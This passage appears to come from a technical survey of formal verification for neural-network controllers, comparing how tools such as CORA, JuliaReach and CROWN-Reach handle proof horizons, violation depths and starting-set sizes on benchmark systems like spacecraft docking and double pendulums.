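The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but no tool has proved the competition's version safe. Its controller has two layers of 256 neurons and chooses one action per second, and the craft must stay within its speed limit for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of speed and position. The sets CORA computed also grew rapidly over the run, although simulations looked stable.

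The starting set probably also makes the proof difficult because it leaves almost no margin. The largest permitted starting speed is 0.28 in each direction, or 0.396 overall. At the closest starting position, 70 in each direction, the speed limit is 0.403, so the craft can start within two percent of the limit, and a slightly loose enclosure is enough to cross it. JuliaReach proved the property in about seven seconds when its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198 overall.

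Induction and barrier certificates can both prove a property over an unlimited horizon. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that defines a set the system cannot leave once inside, and this set contains all the starting states but no bad ones.

Both methods have produced proofs about docking. The proof by Mandal and colleagues establishes progress toward docking, but not docking itself. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* uses a sequence of certificates to guarantee that a docking controller avoids unsafe states and reaches its goal. The competition's problem, which has its own controller and starting set, remains open.

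### How deep are the violations?

Published violations occur at depths of 1 to 51 steps. whiRL, which uses Marabou, found its two Aurora violations at depths 1 and 2. In robot navigation, Rober and colleagues found a flaw that could cause a collision within one step. In the competition, the airplane leaves its permitted range within 7 control steps and the double pendulum within 18. The pendulum that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested fails at step 51.

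These depths overlap with those of the proofs, but finding a violation can take far less work. JuliaReach found the double pendulum's violation in 0.4 seconds by following the motion from one corner of the starting set. Its proof for another double pendulum controller took 825 seconds for a horizon of only 20 steps, though the two problems have different limits and step lengths. In a single run, the state determines every ReLU's phase, so each further step adds about the same amount of work.

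CORA and CROWN-Reach also run random simulations. If many starting states lead to a violation, the simulations can find one at step 500 almost as easily as at step 5. If few do, the simulations may miss it, and only an analysis of the whole set of starting states can find it or rule it out.

A reported violation isn't always the earliest one possible. whiRL and the method by Sotoudeh and Thakur increase the depth gradually, so they find the earliest violation. JuliaReach followed the double pendulum and the airplane from one corner of the set of starting states, and other starting states might fail sooner.

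Some shallow violations provide little information about the controller. In one VerticalCAS instance, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends towards it at 28.5 feet per second. It has to stay more than 100 feet away vertically. Even if the pilot made the strongest permitted climb from the first second, the distance would be 93 to 98 feet after two seconds, so no network could prevent this violation.

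### What a step count leaves out

How much a horizon covers depends most on the length of each step. Twenty steps cover one second for the single pendulum and two seconds for the airplane. CartPole's 500 steps cover ten seconds, while the docking problem's 40 steps cover 40 seconds. A continuous-time proof also covers the states between steps, which a discrete-time proof of the same length does not.

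The size of the starting set matters as much as the number of steps. JuliaReach and CORA both have a 50-step proof for the quadrotor, but CORA's covers a starting set with a trillion times the volume. A table that listed only steps and times would make JuliaReach look better, because its proof took 10 seconds and CORA's took 33.

More state variables don't always make a system harder to verify. CLIPPER took half a second on the cruise-control problem and 79 seconds on the Unicycle, although both have 50 steps and the Unicycle has two fewer variables. The cruise-control equations are almost linear; air resistance is the only nonlinear term. The Unicycle's motion depends on its speed multiplied by the sine and cosine of its heading. It also reaches its goal only at the end of the run, according to Sasaki and colleagues, so the enclosure has to be tight at the last step, where the most error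 has built up.

Controllers with the same number of neurons can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and steer the same robot through the same 30 steps. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at a time, which makes its behaviour less sensitive to small changes. In the official competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

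Computing resources also vary widely. Akinwande and colleagues used a workstation with 16 cores, 64 GB of memory and a consumer graphics card, which is far less than the competition server has. They report that the three-copy analysis by Cai and colleagues took 374 GPU-hours.

A competition's fixed horizon lets researchers compare tools on the same task, but it doesn't show at what horizon each would fail. When a tool improves, it completes the same number of steps in less time. To measure a provable horizon, researchers would have to extend the run until the proof fails, while keeping the system, controller, starting set, step length and budget fixed. CLIPPER's half-second proof for cruise control suggests it could go well beyond 50 steps on that problem, but Akinwande and colleagues don't report longer runs.
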